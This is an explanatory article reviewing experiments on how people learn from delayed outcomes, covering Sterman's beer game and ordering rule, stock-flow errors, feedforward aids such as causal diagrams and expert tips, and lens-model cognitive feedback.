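# How to help people learn when the results of their decisions arrive late

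## Why do people learn so little from results that arrive late?

Researchers in psychology, management science and system dynamics (the field that models how stocks, flows and feedback loops make firms and economies behave) have studied how people learn from delayed results. They find that people who see the consequences of their actions much later often keep making the same mistakes, even with practice and with money at stake. Purchasing managers and central banks face this problem, and so do people who have to judge what an AI agent did over several hours or days. Experimenters have tried many remedies. Whether a remedy can work depends on why people fail to learn, and experiments have explained much of that.

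Using a shower in an unfamiliar house shows most of the difficulty of learning from late results. The water runs cold, so the bather turns the tap towards hot. Nothing happens, so the bather turns it further. Some seconds later the water scalds, the bather wrenches the tap back, and soon the water is freezing again. This is a small *dynamic decision task*, in which a person makes a series of linked decisions and the situation changes both by itself and because of those decisions. The *feedback delay* is the time between turning the tap and feeling the change. The temperature on the skin is *outcome feedback*, which is information about the result but not about how it came about. The *supply line* is whatever a person has ordered or set in motion that has not yet taken effect, which here is the hot water still travelling up the pipe. The bather's *mental model* is a personal picture of what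 causes what in the system. A bather whose mental model leaves out the pipe will keep turning the tap, whereas one who knows about the pipe will turn it once and wait.

### A rule for ordering, worked through

John Sterman of the MIT Sloan School of Management turned this kind of behaviour into a formula. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a working paper for an article of 1989, considered anyone who tries to hold a stock at a target: goods in a warehouse, money in an account, heat in a pot. He proposed that such a person replaces what the stock is expected to lose, adds something to close the gap between the stock and its target, and makes some allowance for what is already on the way. In symbols:

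order = max(0, expected loss + a × (target − stock − b × (supply line − desired supply line)))

Here a is the share of the gap that the person tries to close in each period, and b is the share of the supply line that the person takes into account. The value of b ranges from 0, when the person forgets each order until it arrives, to 1, when the person counts everything on order. Sterman illustrates b = 0 with a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes and stops only when the first plate arrives, with many more dinners still to come. The formula describes the pressures on people, and Sterman did not claim that they calculate any of it. The "max" is there because an order cannot be negative.

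Suppose a shop wants 100 units in stock, sells 10 every period, and waits three periods for each delivery. It normally orders 10 units each period and has two earlier orders on the way just before it places a new one, so its desired supply line is 20 units. Let a be 0.5. A flood then ruins 40 units, leaving 60 in stock.

| Period | Stock, b = 0 | Order, b = 0 | Stock, b = 1 | Order, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
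| 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 120 | 0 | 95 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 130 | 0 | 97.5 | 10.3 |
| 7 | 130 | 0 | 98.8 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 120 | 0 | 99.4 | 10.1 |
| 9 | 110 | 5 | 99.7 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 99.8 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 90 | 15 | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 85 | 17.5 | 100.0 | 10.0 |

Both shopkeepers first order 30 units, 10 to replace sales and 20 towards the gap of 40. One period later nothing has arrived, so the stock is still 60. The shopkeeper with b = 0 sees the same gap and orders another 20 extra, then does the same a third time. By the time the stock is back on target, in period 4, this shopkeeper has ordered 70 units beyond normal sales to fill a gap of 40, and the surplus of 30 takes the stock to 130. Orders then stop and the stock drains, falling to 85 before it rises again, because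 the shopkeeper still ignores what is on the way. The shopkeeper with b = 1 subtracts what is already coming and orders 20 extra, then 10, then 5, and so on, for a total of 40, so the stock never overshoots.

The stock levels the first shopkeeper sees along the way are accurate but misleading, because they reflect decisions made three periods earlier. After the first large order the stock does not move, which looks like proof that the order was too small. In periods 5 and 6 the shopkeeper orders nothing, yet the stock rises and stays up. Anyone who links each result to the most recent decision will conclude that orders hardly matter, or that something outside the shop is moving the stock.

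### What the players of the beer game did

Sterman used the Beer Distribution Game, a board game from MIT for teaching management students, to find out how much of the supply line people take into account. Four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders of the customer below them and order more beer from the supplier above. Deliveries take at least three weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Each player puts a dollar into a pot for the team with the lowest costs. Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock, and demand is four cases a week until week 5, when it rises to eight and stays there. Only the retailer sees this happen, because the players may not talk.

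Sterman collected 48 games over four years, with students and executives as players, and threw out those whose paper records contained serious errors, leaving 11 games with 44 players. The most erratic games tended to have the worst bookkeeping, so the remaining sample makes the players look slightly better than they were. Even so, their costs averaged ten times the benchmark, which is what the ordering rule itself achieves with well-chosen values of a and b and no more information than the players had.

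The pattern was much the same from game to game. Stocks ran down and backlogs grew to an average maximum of 35 cases, then the late deliveries arrived and stocks peaked at an average of 40. The swings also grew up the chain. Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week, but factory orders peaked at 32 on average.

When Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, it accounted for 71% of their variance on average, and the average value of b was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the supply line. In the example of the flooded shop, a b of 0.34 would send the stock up to about 115 and then down to about 95. Players also underestimated how much beer they needed on order to keep deliveries steady. The fitted rule put their desired supply line at about 8 cases, while Sterman put the need at 16 or more. The factory manager in a team called Grizzly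 ignored the supply line entirely and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap every week. Orders reached 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69. The Suds team's factory manager counted the whole supply line and tried to close about a third of the gap each week. This player's distributor behaved even more erratically than Grizzly's, but the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

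After the game, Sterman had the players draw the customer demand they imagined. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many were shocked to learn that demand had risen once and then stayed flat, and some refused to believe it. Asked how they might do better, many proposed better forecasts of demand. Experience may teach such players little, because they blame customers for a wave they produced themselves and so look for the lesson in the wrong place. Playing again gives them more of the same misleading evidence.

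Players who are unsure what customers will order have good reason to order extra, but the swings also appear without that uncertainty. In games that Dogan and Sterman analysed, customers ordered four cases every week, and all the players knew this beforehand. Orders still swung, and the swings again grew along the chain. Some players may have ordered extra to protect themselves against erratic neighbours, but the first analysis of the players' decisions pointed to a failure to understand the delays and the stocks.

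The result does not depend on the board game either. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reported an experiment in which one person made the investment decisions for a simulated economy, with full information, no time limit and no other players to outguess. The same rule accounted for 85% of the variance in decisions, and people again produced large cycles from a smooth input. They underestimated the time between action and response and lost track of what they had already ordered.

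### Why a stock is hard to judge from its flows

A supply line is a stock, with orders flowing in and deliveries flowing out. Keeping track of it means adding up flows over time, and people do this badly even when they have no decision to make. Researchers test the skill by showing people how an inflow and an outflow change over time and asking about the resulting level. People make the same mistake in a wide range of these tasks.

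Suppose 10 litres of water run into a bathtub in the first minute, 9 in the second, 8 in the third and so on, while 5 litres drain away each minute. The tub keeps filling until the inflow drops to 5 litres in the sixth minute. People tend to answer that it is fullest in the first minute, when the inflow is greatest, as if the level had to follow the same pattern as the inflow. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman named this the correlation heuristic in 2009 and found that it persisted across different displays, cover stories and levels of motivation.

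Even patient, careful people can struggle to learn from delayed results. The shopkeeper in the example has to work out from past orders and deliveries how much stock is still on its way, and keep that number in mind. Many people get that kind of sum wrong even when they can see all the flows.

### How much of the damage comes from the delay?

In real systems, delays are combined with other complications, mainly that each decision changes the conditions for the next. Ernst Diehl tried to separate the effects of these two features in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989). People managed production for 30 periods and tried to keep inventory at its target while sales wandered at random. In some rounds more production raised sales, in others it lowered them, and in others it had no effect. When there was an effect, it was strong or moderate and came at once or after two or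 four periods. Each person went through all 13 combinations and knew in advance which one applied.

Diehl scored each round as the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. The average was 0.56 overall, 0.70 when production had no effect on sales, and between 0.44 and 0.56 when the effect was strongest, whether positive or negative. The length of the delay made no measurable difference.

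That last result is weaker evidence against delays than it looks. Nine of the thirteen participants finished the experiment. Diehl told them how long the delay was, which people outside a laboratory have to find out for themselves. He also delayed only the side effect on sales, while production still affected inventory immediately. This is much milder than a delay that leaves a shelf empty for three weeks after the order goes out.

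Other experiments give clearer evidence. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, by Hsiao and Richardson, reviewed 33 of them from 1978 to 1997 and found that delays worsened performance in nearly every study that varied them, in both simple and complicated tasks. The one exception was an early study by Broadbent and Aston, whose task was fairly simple. The review also covers *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, by Diehl and Sterman (1995), a larger follow-up to Diehl's experiment in which performance fell as the feedback from people's own decisions grew stronger. People who search for the best rule should need more time as the task gets harder, but the time per decision did not rise in step with the strength of the feedback or the length of the delay. The evidence on decision time is mixed, because Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, found in 1990 that people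 did spend more time when there was a delay. If Diehl and Sterman's result is the more typical one, people do not notice that the problem has become harder, and so have no reason to change their approach.

### Settling for whatever pays soon

In the beer game, a bad rule leads to visible chaos. Learners can also fail less visibly, when they find a strategy that works tolerably, stop looking, and never discover the better one.

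*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) used computer simulations of learners to identify two mechanisms. First, delay increases the number of possible causes a learner has to compare. If a result depends only on the latest choice among three options, there are three cases. If it depends on the last five choices, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, and the learner needs experience of many of them to know what produced what. The difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Second, learners abandon strategies whose benefits arrive late because they see the drawbacks first. The simulated organisations often settled into routine cycles of action that were worse than others available to them.

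*Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) tested whether more sophisticated learners cope better with delay by simulating four learning procedures, from crude to sophisticated, on a simple task of dividing resources. The summary of Rahmandad's thesis, *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes* (2005), reports that in the same analysis a misperceived delay could impede learning significantly at every level of rationality. The learners were programs, so these results show only that a misperceived delay can impede even a sophisticated learner.

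An experiment with human participants found the same trap. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an early report of the experiment, describes how people ran a simulated service company, choosing each quarter how much to pay staff and how to organise their work. Two combinations were locally good. The "Low Road" kept wages down and jobs simple, and made money quickly. The "High Road", with better pay and more demanding work, cost money at first but was 50% more profitable in the long run. Participants played four training rounds of 24 quarters, with short or long delays and exact or randomly disturbed results, then named the strategy they thought best. The researchers recruited 859 people online, screened them strictly for attention and understanding, and analysed the 249 who finished attentively.

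Long delays pushed people towards the Low Road and reduced the performance of the strategies they chose. Random noise in the results also lowered performance, by about 1,600 on the simulation's performance scale when delays were short but only about 230 when they were long, presumably because people with long delays were learning less that noise could disrupt. The effect of delay was clear on average, but it explains little of the difference between participants' choices, as the whole statistical model accounts for 7% of the variation in performance.

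The published article, *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, reports two experiments and adds experienced managers as participants. Longer delays led both managers and general participants to favour quick returns, so long experience with real delays had evidently not taught the managers to be wary of them. Managers also trusted their prior beliefs more, and they did worse than people without their experience when the simulated firm did not work as they expected.

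### Practice helps in an unchanging game

Sterman's players played the game once, for about 36 simulated weeks, so they may not have had a fair chance to learn. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere (2004) raised this objection and tested it in *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*. They paid 13 students at Carnegie Mellon University to play 20 games of 52 weeks, or 1,040 ordering decisions each, with bonuses for reaching increasingly strict cost targets. The students played the distributor, and the computer played everyone else and simply passed orders along.

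The researchers analysed data from 11 students. In the first game, the students' stock swung above and below zero, as it had for Sterman's players. Their costs then fell until about the ninth game, and by the twentieth the swings had mostly gone. This improvement rules out the most pessimistic view, that people cannot learn to control such a system at all.

It is less clear what the students learned. Demand jumped from four to eight cases in the same week of every game. By the ninth game the students were building up stock before the jump, which they could have done by remembering the week, without understanding delays. Martin and colleagues also wrote a computer program that played the game by recalling similar past situations and adjusting what it had done then. The program had no model of the supply chain's causes and effects, yet its costs fell over the 20 games in much the same pattern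 as the students' costs. The researchers did not claim to have settled whether such learning would carry over to other conditions, though they mentioned preliminary signs that it did.

Older studies had similar results. Practice improved performance in nearly all the studies that Hsiao and Richardson reviewed. But in several of them, people who had learned to control a system could answer questions about it no better than before, and in a few they answered worse. A later experiment that gave people far more practice found that control and explicit knowledge improved together, so the gap may close with more practice.

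Experience helps people less in harder tasks. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed a new product through its market cycle in simulated markets where the strength of the feedback varied. Their performance stayed poor relative to what was possible, and experience did not reduce the harm from complex feedback.

Improvement can therefore mean three different things, and a remedy for late results may achieve one without the others. An experimenter might give players of the beer game a card showing how much to subtract for beer already on order. If their costs fall while they have the card, that is *performance while the help is present*. It shows that the card is useful, even if the players have learned only to follow it. If the experimenter takes the card away and has them play the same game a month later, their costs measure *retention*. If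 the experimenter then changes the demand pattern or the length of the delays, or replaces the brewery with a hospital ward with beds to fill, the result measures *transfer*. The students at Carnegie Mellon improved without a card, but on one scenario and during one course of practice, so their falling costs don't measure retention after a gap or transfer to a new task.

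## Does it help to explain the system before people start?

The shopkeeper who ordered too much after the flood had forgotten the goods already on the way. An obvious remedy is to tell people about such things before they start. *Feedforward* is information about how the system works, or how to act in it, that people receive before acting.

Feedforward is especially attractive when results are delayed. Gonzalez, Martin and Hansberger explain why in *Feedforward Effects on Predictions in a Dynamic Battle Scenario* (2006), using the example of a military commander. Orders take time to have any effect, and news of that effect takes more time to arrive, so a commander who acts only on reports is always responding to a battle that has since changed. Predicting the battle lets the commander act in time, though reports are still needed to deal with surprises.

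Experimenters have tried feedforward in four forms. The most literal is a description or diagram of causes and effects. A diagram of the shop would have one arrow from orders to goods in transit and another, marked with a three-period delay, from goods in transit to stock. A shopkeeper who had left out the goods in transit can see the missing step and add it to their mental model.

A simulator with visible workings, or "glass box", lets the shopkeeper discover the same step by placing orders. Lorries appear on the screen after each order, and the shelves fill three periods later. The shopkeeper can then connect a late delivery with the order that caused it, which they couldn't do from the stock figure alone.

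Verbal advice from an expert can tell people what to do without explaining why, like the card that would show beer-game players how much to subtract. It can correct their decisions without changing their mental models. The advice also has to fit the conditions, so "Order once and then wait three periods" becomes bad advice when the supplier gets slower.

In a replay of an expert's decisions, the learner might watch a skilled shopkeeper order 30 units, then 20, then 15, while the shelf stays half empty. The replay shows the timing and size of each order, which a diagram leaves out, but the learner has to guess the reasons.

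### Why a correct diagram may change nothing

Gary and Wood, two Australian management researchers who tested a causal diagram in 2007, draw on Sterman and others to distinguish two ways people get a system wrong. People may not know which things affect which, or they may know this but be unable to work out how the system will behave over time. A diagram addresses the first problem but does almost nothing about the second.

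Suppose a firm sells a durable product in a town of 1,000 households, each of which buys once. Sales in the first four quarters are 50, 100, 200 and 300, and the manager must decide how much factory capacity to add, which takes two quarters to build. The manager has seen the arrow on the diagram showing that each sale shrinks the pool of future buyers. Because sales are rising, building enough capacity for 500 sales a quarter can still seem reasonable. But 650 households have already bought, leaving only 350. If 250 of those buy in the next quarter, at most 100 buyers will remain when the new capacity opens. The diagram was correct and complete, but the manager still had to add up past sales and look two quarters ahead.

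Expertise doesn't give people this skill either. *Training for Emergencies* (Gonzalez and Brunstein, 2009) describes a test in which medical students looked at graphs such as one of the fluid entering and leaving a patient's body over 30 hours. When asked when the most fluid went in, 95.5% answered correctly, and the same share could say when the most came out. Only 27.3% could say when the body held the most fluid, and 18.2% when it held the least.

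People can also have the relevant facts in front of them and not use them. In another experiment that Gonzalez and Brunstein report, 12 college students diagnosed 56 simulated patients using a table that gave the probability of every symptom under each of four diseases. One symptom was equally likely under all four, so testing for it could not help identify the disease, and every test took time while the patient's health declined. The students still tested for it in 32% of the patients. With practice they learned to favour the more useful tests, but they never stopped using this one.

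Following an explanation also takes attention. In real-time tasks, monitoring the system competes for attention with deciding what to do. *Cognitive Support for Real-Time Dynamic Decision Making* (2001) reports two studies of support for people doing such tasks, including feedforward support. Some kinds of support made performance worse.

### A clickable diagram of a product launch

Gary and Wood, in *Testing the Effects of a System Dynamics Decision Aid on Mental Model Accuracy*, measured both what people learned from a diagram and how well they then performed. In the study, 99 commerce students each ran a company through the launch of a new product, using a modified version of the simulation from *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn*. A round lasted 40 simulated quarters. In the simple version, the company had no competitor, and the player set the price and the target for production capacity.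 The harder version added a competitor, and the player also set the marketing budget.

About half the players in each version received a diagram of the causes and effects in the simulation. Clicking on a variable or an arrow opened a short explanation. These players worked through exercises on the diagram, and could then consult it at any time during three practice rounds. Everybody then answered questionnaires. Gary and Wood took the diagram away before everybody played three more rounds.

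Gary and Wood call those last rounds a transfer phase. But the simulation had not changed, so in the terms used for the beer game the rounds measure retention. They measure it over a short period, because the whole session took at most three hours. Gary and Wood also class their diagram as *cognitive feedback*, meaning information about the relations in a task and about the person's own way of judging. They use "feedforward" only for ready-made decision rules. The diagram is also feedforward in the wider sense, because the players studied it before their first decision.

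The knowledge test had two parts. In one, players drew arrows to show how they thought pairs of variables were linked, or wrote that there was no link. In the other, they saw a graph of one or two variables and picked the graph that showed how another variable would behave. The total adds the share of correct answers in each part, so it runs from 0 to 2, and guessing would score about 0.36. Players also rated the difficulty of the simulation from 1 to 9, as a measure of *cognitive load*, the demand a task makes on working memory. Gary and Wood expressed profit as a fraction of a high benchmark that they found by computer search, and a negative figure is a loss.

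| Version and group | Players | Knowledge (0–2) | Difficulty (1–9) | Profit, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 (diagram gone) | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with diagram | 28 | 1.15 | 4.79 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Simple, without | 23 | 0.89 | 5.22 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Harder, with diagram | 26 | 1.11 | 5.81 | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
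| Harder, without | 22 | 1.06 | 6.36 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The diagram improved people's knowledge by a statistically reliable amount. Nearly all of the gain came in the simple version, where the average rose from 0.89 to 1.15. In the harder version, where people presumably needed the help more, it rose from 1.06 to 1.11.

Gary and Wood found no reliable difference in profit over all six rounds between players with and without the diagram. The diagram taught people the most in the simple version, but there the two groups finished with almost the same profit, at 0.66 and 0.63. In the harder version, the diagram group gained hardly any measured knowledge but finished with twice the profit of the other group. If the diagram worked by improving people's mental models, the larger gain in profit should have come with the larger gain in knowledge.

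The late gap in the harder version may still be real. Gary and Wood's main test averages all six rounds, and the diagram group lost far more money than the control group in the first round, so a gain that appeared only towards the end would be hard to detect in the average. Their separate analysis of the last three rounds also found no effect of the diagram, but it held players' knowledge scores constant, which removed any benefit that came through better knowledge. Gary and Wood suggest the diagram may have helped in this indirect way. Players with higher knowledge scores did earn more afterwards, and knowledge accounted for about 9% of the variation remaining after allowing for other factors. But players took the knowledge test after practising, so a quick learner would score well on the test and in the later rounds with or without a diagram.

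The players' difficulty ratings help explain the poor start. The diagram lowered them by about half a point, which was not statistically reliable, and players rated the diagram itself 4.78 out of 9, nearly as hard as the simple version of the game. Gary and Wood suggest starting people on much simpler diagrams and adding detail as they learn.

They also recount an earlier experiment with a simulated oil industry, by Langley and Morecroft (2004), which had a different result. Players with a causal map did better from the start and kept up their performance when they no longer had the map, but by then players who had seen only their results had almost caught up. In that task, the map seems to have helped people learn faster but not perform better in the end.

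### Better understanding, lower earnings

An earlier experiment showed an even clearer gap between what people knew and how well they performed. The dissertation *Decision making in dynamic environments* tested whether longer instructions, written to help people form a mental picture of the task, would make them better at managing a simulated business. Each participant played alone for nine rounds and could adjust eight variables. Participants received either normal or extensive instructions and saw their results after either every round or every second round.

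People with the extensive instructions scored higher on a knowledge test but earned less money. They also predicted their own results somewhat less accurately, although that difference was not reliable. The dissertation suggests that the extra material may have overloaded people, or that their existing ideas about business, even wrong ones, may have been too stable for instructions to shift. The second explanation fits the results less well, because knowledge scores were higher with the extensive instructions.

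Another possibility is that people who know about more variables use more of them. Those given extensive instructions did use the eight variables more, although the difference was reliable for only two. When results are delayed, using more variables leaves people with more possible causes to tell apart.

Seeing results more often did not help either. People who saw them every round earned less than people who saw them every second round, mainly because the second group did better in the rounds when they saw results. Background differences such as age and experience accounted for much of the variation between participants, and the dissertation acknowledges problems with its method, so the fall in earnings after a fuller explanation is weaker evidence than a clean experiment would give. It still suggests that a fuller explanation can do harm.

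### Three hours with a glass box

People who learn a system from an explanation have to translate it into action. A glass box should spare them some of that work, because they can see how the system works while they act on it. Pronovost, St-Louis and colleagues (2015) tried this with 90 people in *Implicit learning in dynamic decision making*. Some had a three-hour training session with highly interactive feedback tools that showed them the system and the consequences of decisions, while a control group had no training. The aim was *implicit learning*, in which people pick up a skill by doing, without being told the rules.

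The trained group improved on the training scenario, mostly early in the session, but still finished far from the best possible performance. On a later test scenario, they did no better than people who had not trained.

People who did well on the training scenario also tended to do well on the test, but this could just mean that some people are better at such tasks than others. Only the comparison with the control group measures the effect of the training, and it shows no transfer.

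The result is harsh because any useful experience with simulations of this kind might have been expected to give the trained group a head start. But the experiment had no group that practised for three hours with an ordinary, opaque simulator, so it can't show whether the visible workings added anything to the early gains. The published account is also a one-page abstract without scores, so it is unclear how much the two scenarios differed or how sensitive the test was.

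### Ten tips before each battle

Gonzalez and colleagues studied the commander's problem of late news by giving novices advice from an experienced officer. The novices were 22 students with no knowledge of military tactics or of the game used in the experiment, *Command & Conquer Generals*. In this commercial strategy game, the player defends an airfield with 135 units against a computer opponent. To win, the player has to destroy the enemy and keep at least 75% of the defending force.

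After half an hour of training on the controls, everyone fought the same battle ten times. Before each battle, they predicted how likely they were to win. One group then read the same ten pieces of advice each time, from an Army lieutenant colonel with 22 years of service. The advice included immediately sending soldiers with anti-aircraft missiles against attack helicopters, treating enemy scouts near the airfield as the sign of an attack from both front and rear, and keeping a reserve at the base. The other group went straight into battle.

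The tips made no reliable difference to how often players won, what they predicted, or how closely the two matched. In further analysis, the researchers found some signs of an effect. In the second five battles, players with tips won faster than players without them. Their win rate also rose reliably over the ten battles, while the other group's rise was too uneven to be reliable. Their predictions followed the number of enemy attack helicopters they had destroyed in the previous battle. Those helicopters affected the outcome, and one of the tips was about them.

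These signs are weak. Removing the two players who had lost every battle should have left 20 of the original 22, but the researchers report nine in each group and don't explain what happened to the other two. With groups that small, only a very large difference would show up reliably, so the lack of an effect on winning doesn't prove that the tips were useless. The reported statistics imply that the result on faster victories comes from only 13 players, presumably because someone who won nothing in one half of the experiment had no winning time to compare. The researchers also collected many measures, and one or two of those are likely to differ by chance. Finally, finding a reliable trend in one group but not in the other doesn't show a reliable difference between the groups.

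Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that the problem was the form of the advice. Most of the tips were general and left out the cues for when to use them. They came from an expert and may have assumed knowledge that novices lacked. The experimenters made sure that participants read every tip, but could not ensure that they understood it. They proposed more concrete instructions, along with pictures or animations showing students a situation and how the expert responded to it.

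### Watching a skilled player

Gonzalez had already tested something close to that in an experiment published in 2005 in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*. Her later book chapter, *Training Decisions from Experience with Decision-Making Games*, gives the design and the ranking of the groups, but not their sizes or how much their results differed, so it can show which kind of help worked but not how much it helped.

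The task ran in real time, and participants trained on it for a day under one of four conditions. A control group saw only its results. A second group saw more detailed results, broken down into steps. The other two groups played a trial and then watched a replay, either of their own performance or of a highly skilled participant's trial. On the second day everyone did the task again without this help.

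All the groups improved with practice. The people who saw detailed results learned more slowly at first than the control group, probably because the task kept running while they read the details. Those who watched the skilled player began to do better than everyone else about halfway through the training, and they were still ahead on the second day. No other group did better than the control group after the help stopped.

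According to the detailed account of this experiment, adding more outcome feedback did not help, but the control group also had outcome feedback and improved. Gonzalez and colleagues were less precise when they summarised the experiment in the battle paper, writing that outcome feedback had no effect.

People who watched a replay of their own play also had a break and a second look at the task, but they gained nothing lasting from it. The benefit of watching the skilled player must therefore have come from what that player did. Gonzalez and Brunstein likewise concluded that reviewing one's own performance may not be enough when training emergency staff.

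Gonzalez explains the result with the theory behind the program that learned to play the beer game by recalling similar situations. According to this theory, people store each experience as a situation, a decision and a result, and reuse the decisions that worked. Beginners have stored mostly poor decisions, and watching them again makes them easier to recall. Watching a skilled player's replay adds good decisions that beginners might have taken a long time to find alone.

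If the replay worked that way, it may not have changed people's mental models. A learner can remember what a skilled player did at a certain moment without knowing why, and Gonzalez reports how well people performed but not what they understood. Because conditions were the same on both days, some of the advantage could have come from remembering the skilled player's moves, much as the students in the beer game could have remembered the week in which demand jumped. Only a test of transfer to a changed scenario could rule this out.

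We can't tell from these studies whether watching experts works better than reading their advice, because the tips and the replay were tested on different tasks, with different learners and measures of success. The battle study was also too small to support a firm conclusion about written advice. Advice can work in other settings. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993), Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid found that people who managed simulated software projects did better with feedforward than with their results alone, though those who received cognitive feedback did better still.

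## What kind of feedback teaches more than results alone?

Diagrams, simulators and tips reach people before they act, but people can also be helped afterwards, when they try to learn from what happened. By then they nearly always have some feedback, and adding more can do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measurements of how giving people feedback changed their performance. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

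Psychologists developed cognitive feedback as an alternative to results alone. They mostly studied simpler tasks than running a shop or launching a product. In these tasks, a person estimates something from several clues, and the estimate doesn't affect the answer. The research is based on the *lens model*, which specifies precisely what a person would need to know besides the result.

### How the lens model takes a judgment apart

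*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains the model with a study in which doctors looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live. The *cues* are the features a doctor can see on a slide. The *criterion* is the true result, here the number of months the patient survived. A doctor's accuracy is the correlation between the estimates and the criterion. It is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with survival, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

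To find out why a doctor's estimates go wrong, a researcher fits two formulas to the same patients. Both are weighted sums of the same cues. The first predicts how long the patients lived, so its weights show how strongly each feature goes with survival. The second predicts the doctor's estimates, so its weights show how much the doctor relies on each feature. The researcher can then calculate four numbers:

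- Re, the predictability of the task, is the correlation between the true results and the first formula's predictions.
- Rs, the judge's consistency, is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the second formula's predictions. It is low when the judge treats similar cases differently.
- G, the judge's knowledge, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
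- C is the correlation between what the first formula fails to explain in the results and what the second fails to explain in the estimates. It is above 0 when the judge picks up something real that the formulas leave out, such as an unlisted cue or a telling combination of cues.

The four numbers fit together in an equation that Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, attribute to Tucker (1964):

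accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Suppose survival is fairly predictable from the slides (Re = 0.8), and a doctor weights the features almost correctly (G = 0.9) but applies those weights inconsistently (Rs = 0.7). If C is 0, the second term of the equation is 0, and the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

| Doctor | G | Re | Rs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
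| With better knowledge | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| With better consistency | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| With both | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| With perfect knowledge and consistency | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

This doctor gains more from applying a slightly wrong rule consistently than from learning the right rule and applying it inconsistently. Learning more about these cues can't raise the accuracy above 0.80, because the slides don't contain enough information. Only a positive C can add to what the formulas capture. With a C of 0.3 at the start, the second half of the equation would add about 0.13 and raise the doctor's accuracy to 0.63.

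The example also shows why people learn so poorly from results alone. With Re at 0.8, the cues account for 64% of the variation in survival, so a doctor who weights every feature correctly will still see some patients die much sooner or live much longer than expected. The doctor can't tell from one such patient whether the rule was wrong or the patient was unusual. A doctor who changes the rule after every surprise will become less consistent, and if Rs falls to 0.5 while G stays at 0.9, accuracy drops from 0.50 to 0.36.

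Results can be hard to learn from even when they are predictable. Adelman (1981) compared cognitive feedback with outcome feedback in tasks that varied in how much their subject matter hinted at how the cues worked. When it gave no hint, people did better with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the result perfectly. A result shows how far off an estimate was, but the person still has to work out which cue was responsible.

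The standard lens model describes how judgments relate to cues, but not how people think. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* makes this criticism and proposes a version that focuses more on the thought process. A weighted sum can closely match a doctor's estimates even if the doctor never adds anything up, just as Sterman's ordering formula can match the orders of players who don't calculate.

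### Which part of cognitive feedback does the work?

A researcher who has fitted both formulas can give the judge three kinds of information. Task information includes how strongly each cue goes with the true result. Information about the judge covers the weights the person has been using and how consistently they have used them. Information about the match, such as G, compares the task with the judge. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor separated these components and suggested that task information was responsible for the improvements found in earlier experiments.

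Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, compared types of feedback with 133 students, who predicted how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students returned a week later to make the predictions again. Before they did, one group received only task information, another only information about their own judgments, a third both, and a fourth both plus information about how well their judgments matched the task. A fifth group received no feedback.

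The three groups that received task information predicted better than the group without feedback. Students who learned only about their own judgments did no better than those who received no feedback. Adding the other components to task information did not improve predictions further.

Students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was didn't differ between the groups. Asking people which kind of feedback helps them may therefore be a poor way to choose it.

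In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994), Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 323 students and the same task. Each student received one of the four kinds of cognitive feedback, either in words and numbers or as a graphic, and either in the usual form or with further elaboration. Again, performance improved only with task information. Format and elaboration made little difference. Karelaia and Hogarth reached the same conclusion about task information from the learning studies in a much wider collection of research covering 259 task environments from 78 papers.

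An experiment in *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005) complicates this result. Participants estimated the incomes of people who had answered a large American survey, received feedback, and then made the estimates again. Information about their own judgments helped little by itself, as in the baseball experiments. But participants who also received task information became more accurate than everyone else, including those who received only task information. People may need to know the right weights before seeing their own helps them. The extra benefit may also depend on the task, since Balzer and colleagues twice found none.

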